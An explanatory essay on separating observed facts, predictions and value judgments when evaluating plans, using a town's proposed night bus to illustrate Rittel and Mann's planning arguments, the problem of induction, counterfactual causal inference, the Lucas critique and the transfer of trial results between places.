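# Observed facts and predictions in the evaluation of plans, by people and by programs

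## What must an evaluator know about a plan?

Evaluating a plan means judging a proposed course of action before anyone carries it out. Councils do this when they consider a new bus route, legislatures when they debate a tax, and families when they think about moving house. Whether a plan is good depends largely on its effects, which haven't happened yet. The evaluator can look up how things stand today and how similar plans went elsewhere, but has to predict what this plan will do in this place. Someone then has to decide whether those effects are worth having.

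Computer programs now make many of these predictions, usually as numbers. The predicted numbers often appear in the same table as numbers that somebody counted, so a reader can easily confuse the two. A few terms are needed to explain when that matters.

An *observed fact* is a claim about the present or past that is based on measurement or records, such as last year's passenger count on a bus line. A *prediction* is a claim about something that has not yet happened, such as next year's count. A *value judgment* is a claim about what is good, important or worth risking, such as that people ought to have a safe way home at night. These definitions depend on what a claim is about and what it is based on, and have little to do with how certain anyone is. An observed fact can be wrong because a clerk miscounted passengers, and a prediction can be nearly certain, such as that the sun will rise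 tomorrow.

### The planning argument

Much of the thinking about how these claims fit together goes back to Horst Rittel, a design theorist who taught at Berkeley and Stuttgart. In the 1960s, planners hoped that the methods behind the space programme would also work on cities. In his Karlsruhe talk *On the Planning Crisis*, Rittel (1971) considered many of the large projects of this kind failures. He proposed treating planning instead as an argument in which people raise questions, take positions on them and give reasons for and against.

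What does such a reason look like when someone writes it out in full? Thorbjoern Mann (2010), in *The Structure and Evaluation of Planning Arguments*, took up that question. Part of his complaint was about public meetings, where citizens argue over a project and then vote, and nobody can trace the vote back to the arguments. His standard planning argument runs as follows:

- The conclusion: we ought to adopt plan X.
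- The factual-instrumental premise: X will produce Y, given conditions C.
- The deontic premise: we ought to pursue Y. ("Deontic" means concerned with what ought to be.)
- The factual premise: conditions C hold.

In Mann's notation this is D(X), because FI{(X REL Y) | C} and D(Y) and F(C). D marks an "ought" claim, F a factual claim and FI a factual-instrumental one. REL is the relation between the plan and the result, which is usually causation but need not be. For example, someone who supports a night bus because it suits the character of a university town is making a planning argument that involves no forecast.

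People rarely state all of this. Someone who says "We need a night bus, because the nurses can't get home" gives only part of C as a reason. The speaker leaves out the prediction that the nurses would ride the bus and the value judgment that getting them home is the town's responsibility. An evaluator has to supply these missing premises before assessing them.

An evaluator can use observation to check only the premise that C holds, and only when C concerns the present. For example, if C is that the hospital runs a night shift, someone can check the rota, but the claim that it will still run one in two years is a prediction. The premise that X will produce Y is also a prediction if nobody has yet carried out the plan, however much evidence supports it. The premise that we ought to pursue Y is a value judgment.

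The word "factual" can mislead here. Mann applies it both to the claim that C holds and to the claim that X will produce Y, because he mainly wants to separate both from the "ought" claims. That division is reasonable, but it groups the passenger count that a clerk took last year with the one that a planner expects next year. For evaluating forecasts, the distinction between those two counts matters as much as the distinction between fact and value.

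Mann distinguishes claims about the future from goals in another way. He writes that claims about the future need probabilities because nobody can be certain of them. Goals don't take probabilities. "There is a 70% chance that the council will want a night bus" is a forecast about the council, and it leaves open whether the council ought to want one. Mann also says that people debate a proposal because it is "not true yet", so a plan as a whole can't be judged by whether it is true.

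The argument is also inconclusive in the logician's sense, meaning that all the premises can be true and the conclusion still mistaken. It is easy to see how. The bus might draw all the riders its supporters promised and also keep a whole street awake until three. Or a subsidy for shared taxis might have done the same job for half the money. Rittel, in *The Reasoning of Designers*, a paper for a 1987 conference, lists what a planner who is unsure about some measure can ask:

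1. Will it work?
2. Will the things it requires be available?
3. Will it have undesirable side effects or after-effects?
4. Do its advantages outweigh its disadvantages?
5. Is there a better way to get the same result?

A single planning argument covers the first two of these. Side effects need separate arguments, each with a prediction (the bus will wake people up) and a value judgment (whether sleep matters more than a cheap ride home). Rittel thought that planners usually worry more about effects that nobody foresaw or wanted than about the plan not working.

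A real decision therefore rests on many arguments for and against. Mann devised a way for participants to score the arguments and add up the scores, but he warned that even the most thorough discussion may miss some effects.

### The night bus

Suppose a town's buses stop at eleven and its council is considering a night bus. Its staff have calculated that the service would pay for itself at 650 riders a night. Five comparable towns that already run a night bus recorded 380, 450, 600, 820 and 1,250 riders a night.

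In the standard form, the case in favour gives three reasons why the town ought to run the bus. The first is that the bus will carry at least 650 people a night if enough people are out late, the second is that the town ought to have a night service that costs the taxpayer nothing, and the third is that enough people are in fact out late. Somebody can check the third by standing in the square at midnight, but nobody can check the first, and no count will establish the second.

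The five figures are close to the prediction, but they are observed facts about other towns. Two of the five services passed 650 and three fell short, and the staff can get a forecast above or below 650 depending on how they combine the numbers. Any forecast they choose depends on something they have added to the record.

### Performance, and the judgment of performance

Suppose the council goes ahead and the bus carries 600 riders a night. Is that good?

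*Performance* is what a plan does once carried out, described in measurable terms such as riders, costs or deaths avoided. Rittel kept it separate from the judgment of how good the performance is. *Evaluation in a Systems Perspective of Planning* (Mann, 2020) describes a diagram from Rittel's Berkeley lectures that shows the two separately. The planner starts with context variables, which the planner cannot control (for the bus, the weather and the closing time of the bars), and design variables, which the planner can set (the fare, the route, the timetable). Together they determine the performance variables, such as riders per night. The planner then combines the performance variables into an overall judgment and, if it is unfavourable, goes back and changes the fare or the timetable.

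Rittel's test for telling measurement from judgment is whether it matters who does it. Two clerks who count the passengers on the same night should get the same number, and if they don't, one of them has made a mistake. But the town treasurer and the hospital manager can accept the same count of 600 riders and still disagree about whether the bus is worth running. Suppose each rider brings in $2, so the service is 50 riders and $100 short each night, or $36,500 over a year. The treasurer calls the bus a failure, while the hospital manager, whose night staff can finally get home, thinks $100 a night is cheap.

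Rittel concluded that a plan for a city can't be correct or false, only good or bad, in different ways for different people. *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) extended this to policies on social problems generally. The claim applies to a plan as a whole. A forecast within the plan, such as "The bus will carry 650 riders a night", is still true or false, and can be checked after a year of service.

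Rittel also held that one affected person's judgment of a plan cannot be called superior to another's. Many philosophers would disagree, but the distinction between performance and judgment doesn't depend on his claim. Even if there were a right answer about whether the town should spend $36,500 a year on getting people home, the passenger count wouldn't determine it.

Being more systematic does not help much either. An evaluator who distrusts an overall impression can break it into partial judgments, such as those on capital cost, maintenance and safety, and break capital cost down again into construction, site and roofing. Each part still depends on somebody's unaided sense of what is good enough, and somebody still has to combine the parts. As Rittel pointed out, the more carefully evaluators deliberate in this way, the more of these off-hand judgments they have to make. The benefit is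 that other people can see the judgments and object to them.

### Sorting the town's file

The council's file on the night bus might contain the following.

| Item | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Five comparable towns recorded 380, 450, 600, 820 and 1,250 riders a night | Observed fact |
| The hospital runs a night shift and the last bus leaves at eleven | Observed fact |
| The hospital will still run a night shift in two years | Prediction |
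| The service will break even at 650 riders a night | Prediction |
| The bus will carry at least 650 riders a night | Prediction |
| Local taxi drivers will lose fares | Prediction |
| Most residents who answered a survey want a night bus | Observed fact |
| The town ought to give people a way home at night | Value judgment |
| A night service ought to cover its own costs | Value judgment |
| A year of losses is a risk worth taking | Value judgment |

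The break-even figure is calculated from two forecasts, though it seems like the firmest number in the file. If a night's service will cost $1,300 and the average rider will pay $2, the bus needs 650 riders to break even. If wages and fuel raise the cost by a tenth, to $1,430, it needs 715. Although 650 is a prediction, the example keeps it fixed from here on, as councils tend to do with such figures.

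Calling the five towns "comparable" also involves an assumption. The towns' similar size is a matter of record, but it is an assumption that similar size leads to similar ridership. Without some assumption of this kind, the five figures are of no use to this town.

A survey result is an observed fact about what people value, not a value judgment. In one of Rittel's examples, a planner reasons that 58% of the population say they want a freeway, so he will seek to provide one. The planner has assumed that everyone should get what the majority say they want, which is debatable. In another example, demand for electricity is growing by 7% a year, so supposedly the country must build eight nuclear power plants by 1995, but it could also try to reduce demand. Rittel thought politicians and planners liked this way of talking because it relieved them of responsibility by implying that they had no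 choice given the facts.

A councillor who says "three of the five towns fell short of 650, so we can't run the bus" is doing the same. The only reason given is an observed fact, but the conclusion also depends on the prediction that this town will do as those three did, and on the value judgment that a service that loses money isn't worth running. Even the requirement that the bus pay for itself is the council's choice. Rittel gave the example of a firm that trucks prefabricated building parts and treats the lowest underpass on its routes as a limit on their height. The firm could pay to raise the underpass or fly the parts over it by helicopter. It has decided, perhaps sensibly, to accept the limit, but hasn't noticed that this was a decision.

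The council's decision depends mostly on how many people will ride its own bus, which nobody can look up. Someone has to estimate the number, and increasingly a program does. Rittel and Mann both had doubts about computers in planning. In 1971, Rittel thought a computer might help to generate ideas but was useless for judging them. Mann, in 2010, was writing about expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from a store of facts and rules. He objected that such a store must be free of contradictions, whereas a debate about a plan is full of them, and that nobody can know in advance how a plan will affect people and how they will react. The first objection is weaker now, because statistical programs routinely learn from messy and conflicting records. The second applies to human forecasters as well as programs.

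Neither objection rules out a more limited use, in which the program predicts the ridership, the costs and the taxi drivers' losses, and the council still makes the value judgments. On paper, this division is consistent with every distinction in the table. How does the evaluation change when a program fills in the predicted items?

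## Can anything about a plan's future performance be observed?

If the council could observe how its night bus will perform, it wouldn't need a planner or a program to predict it. People often confuse the question of whether there is already a fact about how many people will ride the bus next year with the question of whether anybody could observe such a fact.

### Whether there is a fact yet

Philosophers have argued about this since the fourth century BC, when Aristotle, in *On interpretation, chapter 9*, considered a sea battle that might take place tomorrow. If one person says today that there will be a battle and another says there won't, it seems that one of them must be right. But if it is already true that there will be a battle, apparently the battle can't fail to happen, and if it is already false, the battle can't happen. The same reasoning applies to every other event, so whatever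 happens has to happen. Aristotle saw that there would then be no point in deliberating about anything, because the result would have been fixed ten thousand years ago.

He rejected that conclusion because people's deliberations and actions clearly help cause what happens. On the usual reading, he answered that a battle must either happen tomorrow or not, but that neither prediction is true yet, although one may be more likely than the other.

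Philosophers call statements about things that may or may not happen *future contingents*. The main replies to Aristotle's problem all have costs, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*:

- Jan Łukasiewicz, a Polish logician, gave future contingents a third value, "indeterminate". On his scheme, "Either there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there won't" is indeterminate too, though it seems certain.
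- Supervaluationists count a prediction as true only if it comes true in every possible future. That rescues "battle or no battle", but it makes truth too much like inevitability. Someone who has bet on a horse hopes that "It will win" is true, and doesn't hope that the win is inevitable.
- John MacFarlane holds that the answer depends on when someone assesses the prediction. Today it is neither true nor false, and tomorrow, in the middle of the battle, the same prediction is true. Like the supervaluationists, he has to explain why it seems correct to assert today that the sun will rise tomorrow.
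- William of Ockham, a medieval logician, held that predictions are already true or false, depending on what will actually happen, and that one can be true without having to be. His followers must explain what singles out one future as the actual one while the others remain possible.

The council can't observe next year's ridership whichever of these views is right. There may already be a true number, perhaps 600 a night, as Ockham's view implies, but the council has no way of finding it out, and if Łukasiewicz was right, there isn't yet a number to find. Even a fatalist, who thinks the number is inevitable, can't look it up. Some philosophers call the actual future the "thin red line". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Future Contingents* mention a suggestion that the line should be infrared, because it could exist without mortals being able to see it.

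The dispute about future contingents is over whether statements about them are already true or false, but an evaluator's problem is not knowing what will happen. If the forecast was 650 and the count after a year of service was 600, all these philosophers would score the forecast the same way.

### What observed cases leave open

The council does have observations of other bus services, but how much can it learn from them about this one? In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the philosopher David Hume argued that past experience gives certain information "of those precise objects only, and that precise period of time". He asked what reasoning leads from the observation that yesterday's bread nourished him to the separate claim that the next loaf will.

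Hume considered two kinds of reasoning that might show that the future will resemble the past. A logical proof cannot show this, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature changes course, for example that trees flourish in December and decay in May. An argument from experience would be that the future has always resembled the past so far, but concluding from this that it will continue to do so assumes the very thing in question.

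Hume thought people should keep learning from experience, and wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute its authority. Philosophers have since offered many replies to him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* covers several, including Peter Strawson's view that the problem rests on a conceptual misunderstanding. If one of these replies succeeds, it shows that inferring unobserved cases from observed ones is reasonable, but the council would still be inferring its ridership rather than observing it.

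In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a further difficulty, which is that even someone who assumes the future will resemble the past has to say in what respect. He illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2040, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit the prediction that emeralds first examined in 2041 will be green just as well as the prediction that they will be grue, and therefore blue.

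Goodman argued that "green" can be defined with a date just as "grue" is, so the date alone doesn't make "grue" a rigged word. He introduced a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2040, and otherwise bleen", and would think "green" was the rigged word. Goodman's own solution was to prefer words with a longer history of use in predictions. That may be sensible, but it relies on the history of people's predictions as well as on the emeralds.

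The difficulty with grue also arises with the ordinary numbers that planners use. Suppose a night bus service carried 400, 450 and 500 riders a night in its first three years. The formula 400 + 50(n − 1), where n is the year, fits these counts and gives 550 for the fourth year. The formula 400 + 50(n − 1) − 25(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) fits them equally well but gives 400 for the fourth year. A planner may have good reasons to prefer the straight line, or to expect growth to stop once everybody who wants the bus is using it, but those reasons must come from something other than the three counts.

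Choosing a description can cause trouble, just as choosing a formula can. The five towns in the council's file are all "towns of about this size" and all "towns that had already decided to run a night bus". The council's own town fits only the first description. The council can't tell from the passenger counts which description to base its prediction on.

### Looking for something to observe

Still, there may be some observation that is closer to the plan than the records of other towns. Evaluators have several to choose from.

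A count of the people in the square at midnight can show that some need to get home, but not how many will take the bus, since some will go on walking or sharing a taxi.

The five towns' counts are observations of how similar plans performed, so they are more useful than a count of people in a square. But to apply them here, the council has to *extrapolate*, which means reasoning from observed cases to an unobserved one using assumptions about how they are alike.

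Suppose the council pilots the bus for eight weekends in autumn and counts 700 riders a night. This is probably the best evidence it can get in advance, because the pilot uses the same town, streets and passengers as the planned service. But the council has only observed how an eight-weekend service performs. Later ridership may be lower than 700, because some people will have tried the bus out of curiosity and won't come back. It may also be higher, since people are unlikely to sell a car or take a night job because of a bus that may be gone by December.

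A pilot can also change the place where it runs. Rittel and Webber held that every attempt to solve a social problem counts, because planners can't undo its consequences and start again. This is much truer of an urban motorway than of eight weekends of buses, which is a reason to prefer pilots where they are cheap and reversible.

**Prototypes and models.** The council can borrow a bus and check that it gets up the hill by the hospital. If it does, the council can be fairly confident that another bus of the same type will too. Most models are less like the real thing. Rittel described sketches, cardboard models and mathematical models as ways for designers to perceive and manipulate something indirectly before they intervene in earnest. Someone who runs a computer simulation of the night bus observes what the simulation does. If it produces a figure of 680 riders, that output is an observed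 fact, but the claim that 680 people will ride is a prediction.

**Early indicators.** Before the service starts, the council might count advance sales of monthly passes. These sales are evidence that people intend to ride, but some buyers may not follow through. Once the service has started, the council can count the first week's riders. That count is an observation of the plan's own performance, but it covers only one week, and the council is deciding about years. As the service runs, more of its performance is observed and less is left to predict, but any decision about whether to continue it concerns the performance still to come.

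The plan's own text is the most promising candidate, because some features of a plan seem to be settled in advance. If the plan sets a fare of $2, for example, it seems the council could learn the future fare by reading the plan.

The council can read what the plan specifies and work out what follows from it. For example, a bus every half hour from 11:30 until 3:00 means eight departures. Councillors can raise some objections without forecasting anything, for instance if the route on the map misses the hospital.

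But the claim that passengers will pay $2 is a prediction that the council will adopt the plan and stick to it, and people often don't do what a plan specifies. *Vain foresight* (Kaza 2018) describes a study of downtown Providence, Rhode Island, for which public and private bodies had made 20 plans since the late 1950s. By the mid-2000s, only a few of the actions and designs in any of them had become reality. Kaza doesn't regard the rest as wasted, since later planners reused some of the ideas. Even if the fare stays at $2, reading it in the plan doesn't reveal how many people will ride or how much money will come in.

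### Waiting for the result

An evaluator who can't observe a plan's performance in advance might propose to wait. After a year of service, the council can look up how many people rode the bus, and the evaluator might argue that this shows what the plan did.

The town's year with the bus shows how things went with it. The effect of the bus is the difference between that and how things would have gone that year without it, which the town could not observe. What would have happened under the option that nobody took is usually called the *counterfactual*.

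The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, put this in a form that researchers still use. Take a unit u, which may be a person, a plot of land or a town, and two options, a treatment t and a control c. Let Y<sub>t</sub>(u) be the result if the unit gets the treatment, and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) the result if the same unit gets the control instead. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

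Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u).

Nobody can observe the same unit's outcome under both a treatment and its alternative, so nobody can observe the treatment's effect on that unit. Holland called this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. In one of his examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test. The teacher sees the child's score, but not the score the same child would have got after a year of the standard programme.

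Suppose the town had 40 night-time road injuries in the year before the bus started and 31 in the year after. The drop of nine is an observed fact, but the bus's effect depends on how many injuries there would have been in the second year without it. If there would have been 40, the bus prevented nine. If a mild winter, for example, would have reduced them to 31 anyway, it prevented none. If there would have been 25, the bus added six, perhaps because people ran across the road to catch it.

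In some cases the missing term seems easy to fill in. Holland considers someone who flicks a light switch and feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That is reasonable but rests on an assumption, and the person would be less sure if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. The missing term is also easy to fill in for the number of riders on the night bus, since without the bus there would have been none. It is harder to fill in for injuries, taxi drivers' incomes and the number of nurses who get home safely, which are closer to what the council cares about.

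Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the unit stays the same in the relevant respects. The council does this if it assumes that there would have been 40 injuries without the bus because there were 40 the year before. The other is to estimate an average effect over many units instead of the effect on one. A government could do this by choosing 30 of 60 towns by lot, giving them a night bus and comparing the average number of injuries in the two groups. But an average reduction of five injuries might mean five in every town, or ten in half of them and none in the rest, so it wouldn't reveal the effect in this town. Holland pointed out that both methods depend on assumptions that nobody can test, but he didn't conclude that causal inference is hopeless. A well-designed experiment needs far weaker assumptions than a comparison of two years in one town.

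Someone evaluating a plan beforehand can observe even less. *Problem of causal inference*, a text on the same difficulty in medicine, gives the example of Joyce, a patient who lives for four years after the standard treatment and would have died after one year if she had had new surgery. The text adds that before she is treated, there is no outcome to observe. Similarly, the council voting on the bus doesn't know next year's injuries either with the bus or without it.

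It can also be unclear which plan produced a result. Kaza cites a study that found 43 plans in effect at once in McHenry County, Illinois, some of which were meant to contradict others about where to build roads. If the night bus starts in the same year as a police campaign against drunk driving and a change in the hospital's shifts, a single injury count reflects all three changes. If the council also changes the route in March and the fare in June, the year's figures don't measure the performance of the plan it voted for.

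Rittel and Webber claimed that planning problems of this kind have no immediate or ultimate test. A plan's consequences keep spreading, and later ones may outweigh the intended ones, so it is unclear when the council should stop counting them. The bus might look like a success for two years, until the last taxi firm closes and leaves patients with no way to reach the hospital on a Sunday morning. Five years after that, it might look like a success again because a minibus company has moved in.

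Because a plan's consequences keep spreading, there is good reason to distrust a verdict on the whole plan after twelve months. This is true of private decisions, such as moving house, as well as public planning. But people can still check a forecast that has a date, such as 650 riders a night in the first year.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

A sceptic could object that the contrast between observation and prediction is exaggerated. All observation involves inference. An automatic counter on a bus door registers interruptions of a light beam, and the staff infer that each one was a passenger and not a suitcase. Hume noticed that people also infer present facts they can't see, as when a letter convinces someone that a friend is in France. Some predictions, moreover, are extremely safe. Astronomers can give the time of an eclipse to within a minute decades ahead, while nobody knows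 whether a mosquito annoyed Caesar as he crossed the Rubicon (an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The sceptic could therefore propose ranking all claims by certainty alone, whether they are observed or predicted.

In Mann's method for scoring arguments, participants rate the plausibility of every premise from −1 to +1, with 0 for "don't know", whether the premise concerns the present, the future or what ought to be done. A single scale is convenient for adding up the arguments.

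Much of the objection is correct, and if the distinction were about certainty, the eclipse would refute it.

Evidence about the past and evidence about the future still differ in where they can come from. Last year's passengers left traces by getting on the bus, such as the clerk's tally, the fares in the cash box and the security camera footage. Next year's journeys have left none, and even an advance ticket results from somebody's intention to travel, not from the journey. Evidence about next year therefore has to come from other things, such as earlier passengers, other towns or people's stated plans, together with an assumption that connects them to next year's bus. The same is true of the eclipse. Astronomers have no record of it, only records of where the Moon and the Earth have been and an extremely well-tested theory of how they move.

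Caesar's mosquito is no counterexample, since a claim about a past event isn't an observed fact either if nobody recorded the event. The injuries that the town would have had without the bus also aren't observed facts, even though the year is over, because they never happened and so left no trace.

Predictions can be excellent when, as with an eclipse, the mechanism is simple, the record is long and nobody's choices can change the result. A forecast of a night bus's ridership has none of these advantages. Ridership depends on what thousands of people decide, and partly on what the council decides after reading the forecast.

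The difference also matters when people disagree. Suppose a councillor gives a plausibility of 0.6 to both last year's count on the evening bus and next year's forecast for the night bus. If someone doubts the count, the clerk can check it against the cash box. The night bus has no takings yet, so anyone who doubts the forecast has to ask the council to examine why five other towns were thought to be a guide to this one.

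## How is evidence from other cases carried over to a new plan?

The council can use the five towns to predict how many people will ride its own bus only if it assumes that those towns resemble its own in ways that affect ridership. Forecasters usually extrapolate by continuing a trend, looking up how similar plans did, running a causal model or applying the result of a trial. Each method needs its own assumption, so a council that knows which method its staff used knows which assumption to ask them about.

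### Trends and similar plans

Say the town's eleven o'clock bus carried 200 riders a night three years ago, 220 the year after and 240 last year. A forecaster who continues the trend expects 260 this year, assuming that whatever has been adding 20 riders a year will keep adding them. This is often reasonable over a year or two if nobody intervenes, but a plan changes what riders do. Once a night bus runs until three, some of those 260 people will stay out later and take that instead. The trend is still useful for estimating the counterfactual, which is the number of people who would have taken the eleven o'clock bus without the plan. It can't be used to predict how many will take the night bus, because there are no earlier figures to extend.

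The forecaster can instead look up how a class of similar plans turned out. Two of the five comparable towns passed 650 riders, so someone who knew nothing else might put this town's chance of doing so at 40%. That estimate treats the town as a random draw from the class, and so assumes that nothing special about it makes much difference to ridership. One advantage of the method is that the records already include the effects of strikes, wet winters and other troubles that a planner might not think of.

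Choosing the class is difficult. Suppose the towns with 600, 820 and 1,250 riders have universities and the other two don't. Then two of the three university towns passed 650 riders, and neither of the others did. A town without a university would get a 40% chance based on all five towns, but a 0% chance based on the two without universities. Those two resemble it more closely, but two towns are very little evidence. The five figures may also be too high, because the council's file covers only towns that already run a night bus and leaves out any that started one and gave up.

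### Causal models

If all five towns charge $2, neither method helps the council much in predicting what would happen at a fare of $3. The forecaster needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how some things depend on others. A very simple one multiplies the number of people out after eleven by the share who live near the route, then by the share of those who would take a bus at a given fare. If 2,000 people are out, half of them live near the route, and 60% of those would pay $2, the model gives 600 riders. If only 40% would pay $3, it gives 400.

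Pearl and Bareinboim describe the general form of such models in *External Validity* (2014). Each equation represents a process that determines one variable from others, and the modeller assumes that the process stays the same unless somebody intervenes on it. To work out the effect of an intervention, the modeller replaces the equation for one variable with a chosen value x, written do(x), and leaves the rest of the model alone. Setting a fare of $3 is different from finding a town that charges $3, because towns that charge more may have richer residents. Leaving a variable out of an equation is also an assumption. If the weather isn't in the equation for ridership, the modeller is assuming that rain makes no difference once everything in the equation is fixed.

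Can the modeller really leave the rest of the model alone? The best-known doubt comes from the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time had large statistical models of whole economies, which forecast the near future well, and they were using the same models to compare policies. In Lucas's notation such a model has the form

y<sub>t+1</sub> = F(y<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, θ, e<sub>t</sub>).

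Here y is the state of the economy, x is policy and other outside influences, θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data, and e is random shocks. To compare two policies, economists put different values of x into the model without changing F or θ. Lucas objected that F and θ summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend partly on what they expect from policy. If the policy changes, those decisions may change, and then F and θ change too. This objection is now called the *Lucas critique*.

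One of his examples is household spending. In a theory he took from Milton Friedman, people spend a fraction k of the income they regard as lasting, and a windfall hardly affects what they spend. Suppose that income is the sum of a lasting part p and a temporary part v, which vary independently. An economist who compares spending with total income will find that each extra dollar of income goes with extra spending of

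k × Var(p) / (Var(p) + Var(v)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much something varies. If k is 0.9 and the two parts vary equally, the answer is 45 cents. The economist could use that figure to forecast spending for years and do well. But if the government then brings in a tax cut of $100 a year that everyone expects to last, people will spend an extra $90, and the model's forecast will be $45.

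Lucas thought a popular argument for inflation rested on the same mistake. Prices and wages had tended to rise faster in booms, and the models implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting permanently higher inflation. The past relation was real, but people had formed their habits under the old policy and could change them under a new one.

A good forecasting record doesn't by itself show that a model can evaluate a policy. Lucas granted that the models forecast well, but he pointed out that forecasters kept re-estimating them and adjusted the equations when the errors ran in one direction for a while. These corrections improve forecasts of next quarter's figures, but they don't help predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried yet.

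The night bus model has the same weakness. People in the town decide when to go home knowing that the last bus leaves at eleven, so the 2,000 who stay out later are mostly those with a car, taxi money or a short walk, who need the bus least. Other people may start staying out later once the night bus runs. The figure of 2,000 is an observed fact, but it partly results from the policy the council means to change.

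Lucas claimed that policy simulations with these models could "in principle, provide no useful information" about a policy's actual consequences, which is too strong as a general rule for plans. Lucas also wrote that people usually adapt slowly, so an old relation may hold for some time before it fails. Keynesian economists later tested whether policy changes had altered behaviour enough to explain the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and they generally looked for other explanations. How much people will adapt depends on the plan. Raising a fare from $2 to $2.10 will hardly change when anyone goes home, but running buses until 3 a.m. might.

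The same thing can happen in a single village. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, retells a case that Steel took from the anthropologist James Scott. A government irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first both landowners and labourers were better off. But the landowners now had to harvest quickly to get the next crop in, and they found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire people. The labourers lost wages, along with the feasts and harvest bonuses that rich farmers had used to secure workers. An adviser who predicted the labourers' new earnings by doubling what they had earned from one harvest would have been badly wrong.

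### Carrying over the result of a trial

If another town has already tested a night bus, the council can start from the measured result and correct it for differences between the towns. Pearl and Bareinboim give a formula for the simplest case:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

P denotes probabilities where the trial was held, and P\* denotes probabilities in the new town. For the bus, x is running the service, y is riding it and z is a resident's age group. The left side is the chance that a resident of the new town rides if the council runs the bus. To calculate it, the forecaster multiplies the trial's result for each age group by that group's share of the new town's population, then adds up the products.

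Suppose the pilot drew 50 riders a night per 1,000 residents under thirty and 10 per 1,000 older residents. For a town where 60% of people are under thirty, the forecast is

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 riders per 1,000 residents.

For a town where 20% are under thirty, it is

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 riders per 1,000.

If both towns have 20,000 residents, the bus would have 680 riders in the younger town and 360 in the older one, so the same pilot is evidence for the bus in the younger town and against it in the older one.

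The formula corrects for differences in the mix of ages, but it works only if people of the same age are equally likely to ride the bus in both towns. The fare, hours and convenience of the route must therefore be the same. People of the same age also must not differ between the towns in other things that affect riding, such as owning a car or living within walking distance of the bars. The council couldn't detect such a difference from its age statistics. If under-thirties in the younger town mostly drive, and only 25 per 1,000 would ride, the town gets 19 riders per 1,000, or 380 a night.

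Pearl and Bareinboim use a diagram to show what a researcher assumes when applying findings from one place to another. The researcher marks every process that may differ between the two places and assumes that the unmarked ones are the same. If the researcher marks every process, nothing learned in one place carries over to the other.

The formula can also be wrong when the assumptions look harmless. In one of their examples, researchers want to apply the result of a Los Angeles trial to New York. Age affects how people respond to the treatment, but the researchers have recorded only language skills, which are a sign of age and have no effect of their own. Skills differ between the cities. If the two cities have the same ages but New Yorkers learn the skills younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and correcting it for skills would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older,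 the result needs correcting. The researchers can't tell from the skill records which of these is true, so they have to know why the skills differ.

A different error arises if the plan changes z. Suppose the pilot drew 300 riders per 1,000 people who were out after eleven. The council counts 2,000 people out late in its own town and expects 600 riders. But the bus may bring more people out, and if it brings the number to 2,500, the same rate gives 750 riders. The forecaster also needs to predict the share of people who will be out once the bus is running.

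For more complicated diagrams, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that finds a correct formula whenever one exists. A computer can then settle whether a result carries over, if the diagram is right. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that getting the diagram right depends on facts about both towns and so takes more knowledge than a causal diagram of one place. They also suspect that researchers prefer listing what might go wrong to stating their assumptions, because an explicit assumption invites criticism.

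In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) finds assumptions of this kind throughout US drug approval. Volunteers in a trial may respond differently from other patients. In most trials neither patient nor doctor knows who is getting the drug, while in ordinary practice both know. Even the longest trials typically last two or three years, so when a drug is meant to prevent heart attacks, researchers often measure cholesterol or blood pressure instead.

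A small trial may not show what a plan would do at full scale. A small vaccine trial can show whether the vaccine protects the people who get it, but not how far infections would fall if most of the population were vaccinated. Similarly, a pilot on one bus route may have no effect on taxi firms, while a service covering the whole town could put them out of business.

### Supporting factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Jeremy Hardie approach the same problem without formulas in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). One of their main cases is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which gave extra food to malnourished young children and taught their mothers about nutrition. Heaver (2002), in the World Bank paper *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, counts it among the very few programmes anywhere that have reduced malnutrition on a large scale over a long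 period. He attributes this to good strategy, strong commitment and careful design in the field.

Planners could try to copy all of those things, and Bangladesh set up a similar programme, but the results were disappointing. Cartwright and Hardie attribute this to how families handled food. In many of the Bangladeshi families, the mother didn't decide what the children ate. Men did the shopping, and a mother-in-law often ran the kitchen, so the programme was teaching the wrong person. Some families also replaced the child's usual meals with the extra food, or gave it to someone else.

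Cartwright and Hardie call the other things a policy needs to work its *supporting factors*. A match lights only if it is dry and there is oxygen, and teaching mothers improves children's diets only if mothers control the food. In Tamil Nadu, mothers had enough control over the food that nobody running the programme had to think about it. A trial there could show that the programme worked without showing that it depended on who controlled the food.

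They treat "it worked there" as one premise in an argument that it will work here. The planner also has to show that the policy can play the same causal role in the new place and that the supporting factors are present. Sometimes the planner has to describe the policy more abstractly to see what carries over. For example, "teach the mothers" failed in Bangladesh. What worked in Tamil Nadu might be better described as "teach whoever decides what the child eats", which would have led to different classes in Bangladesh.

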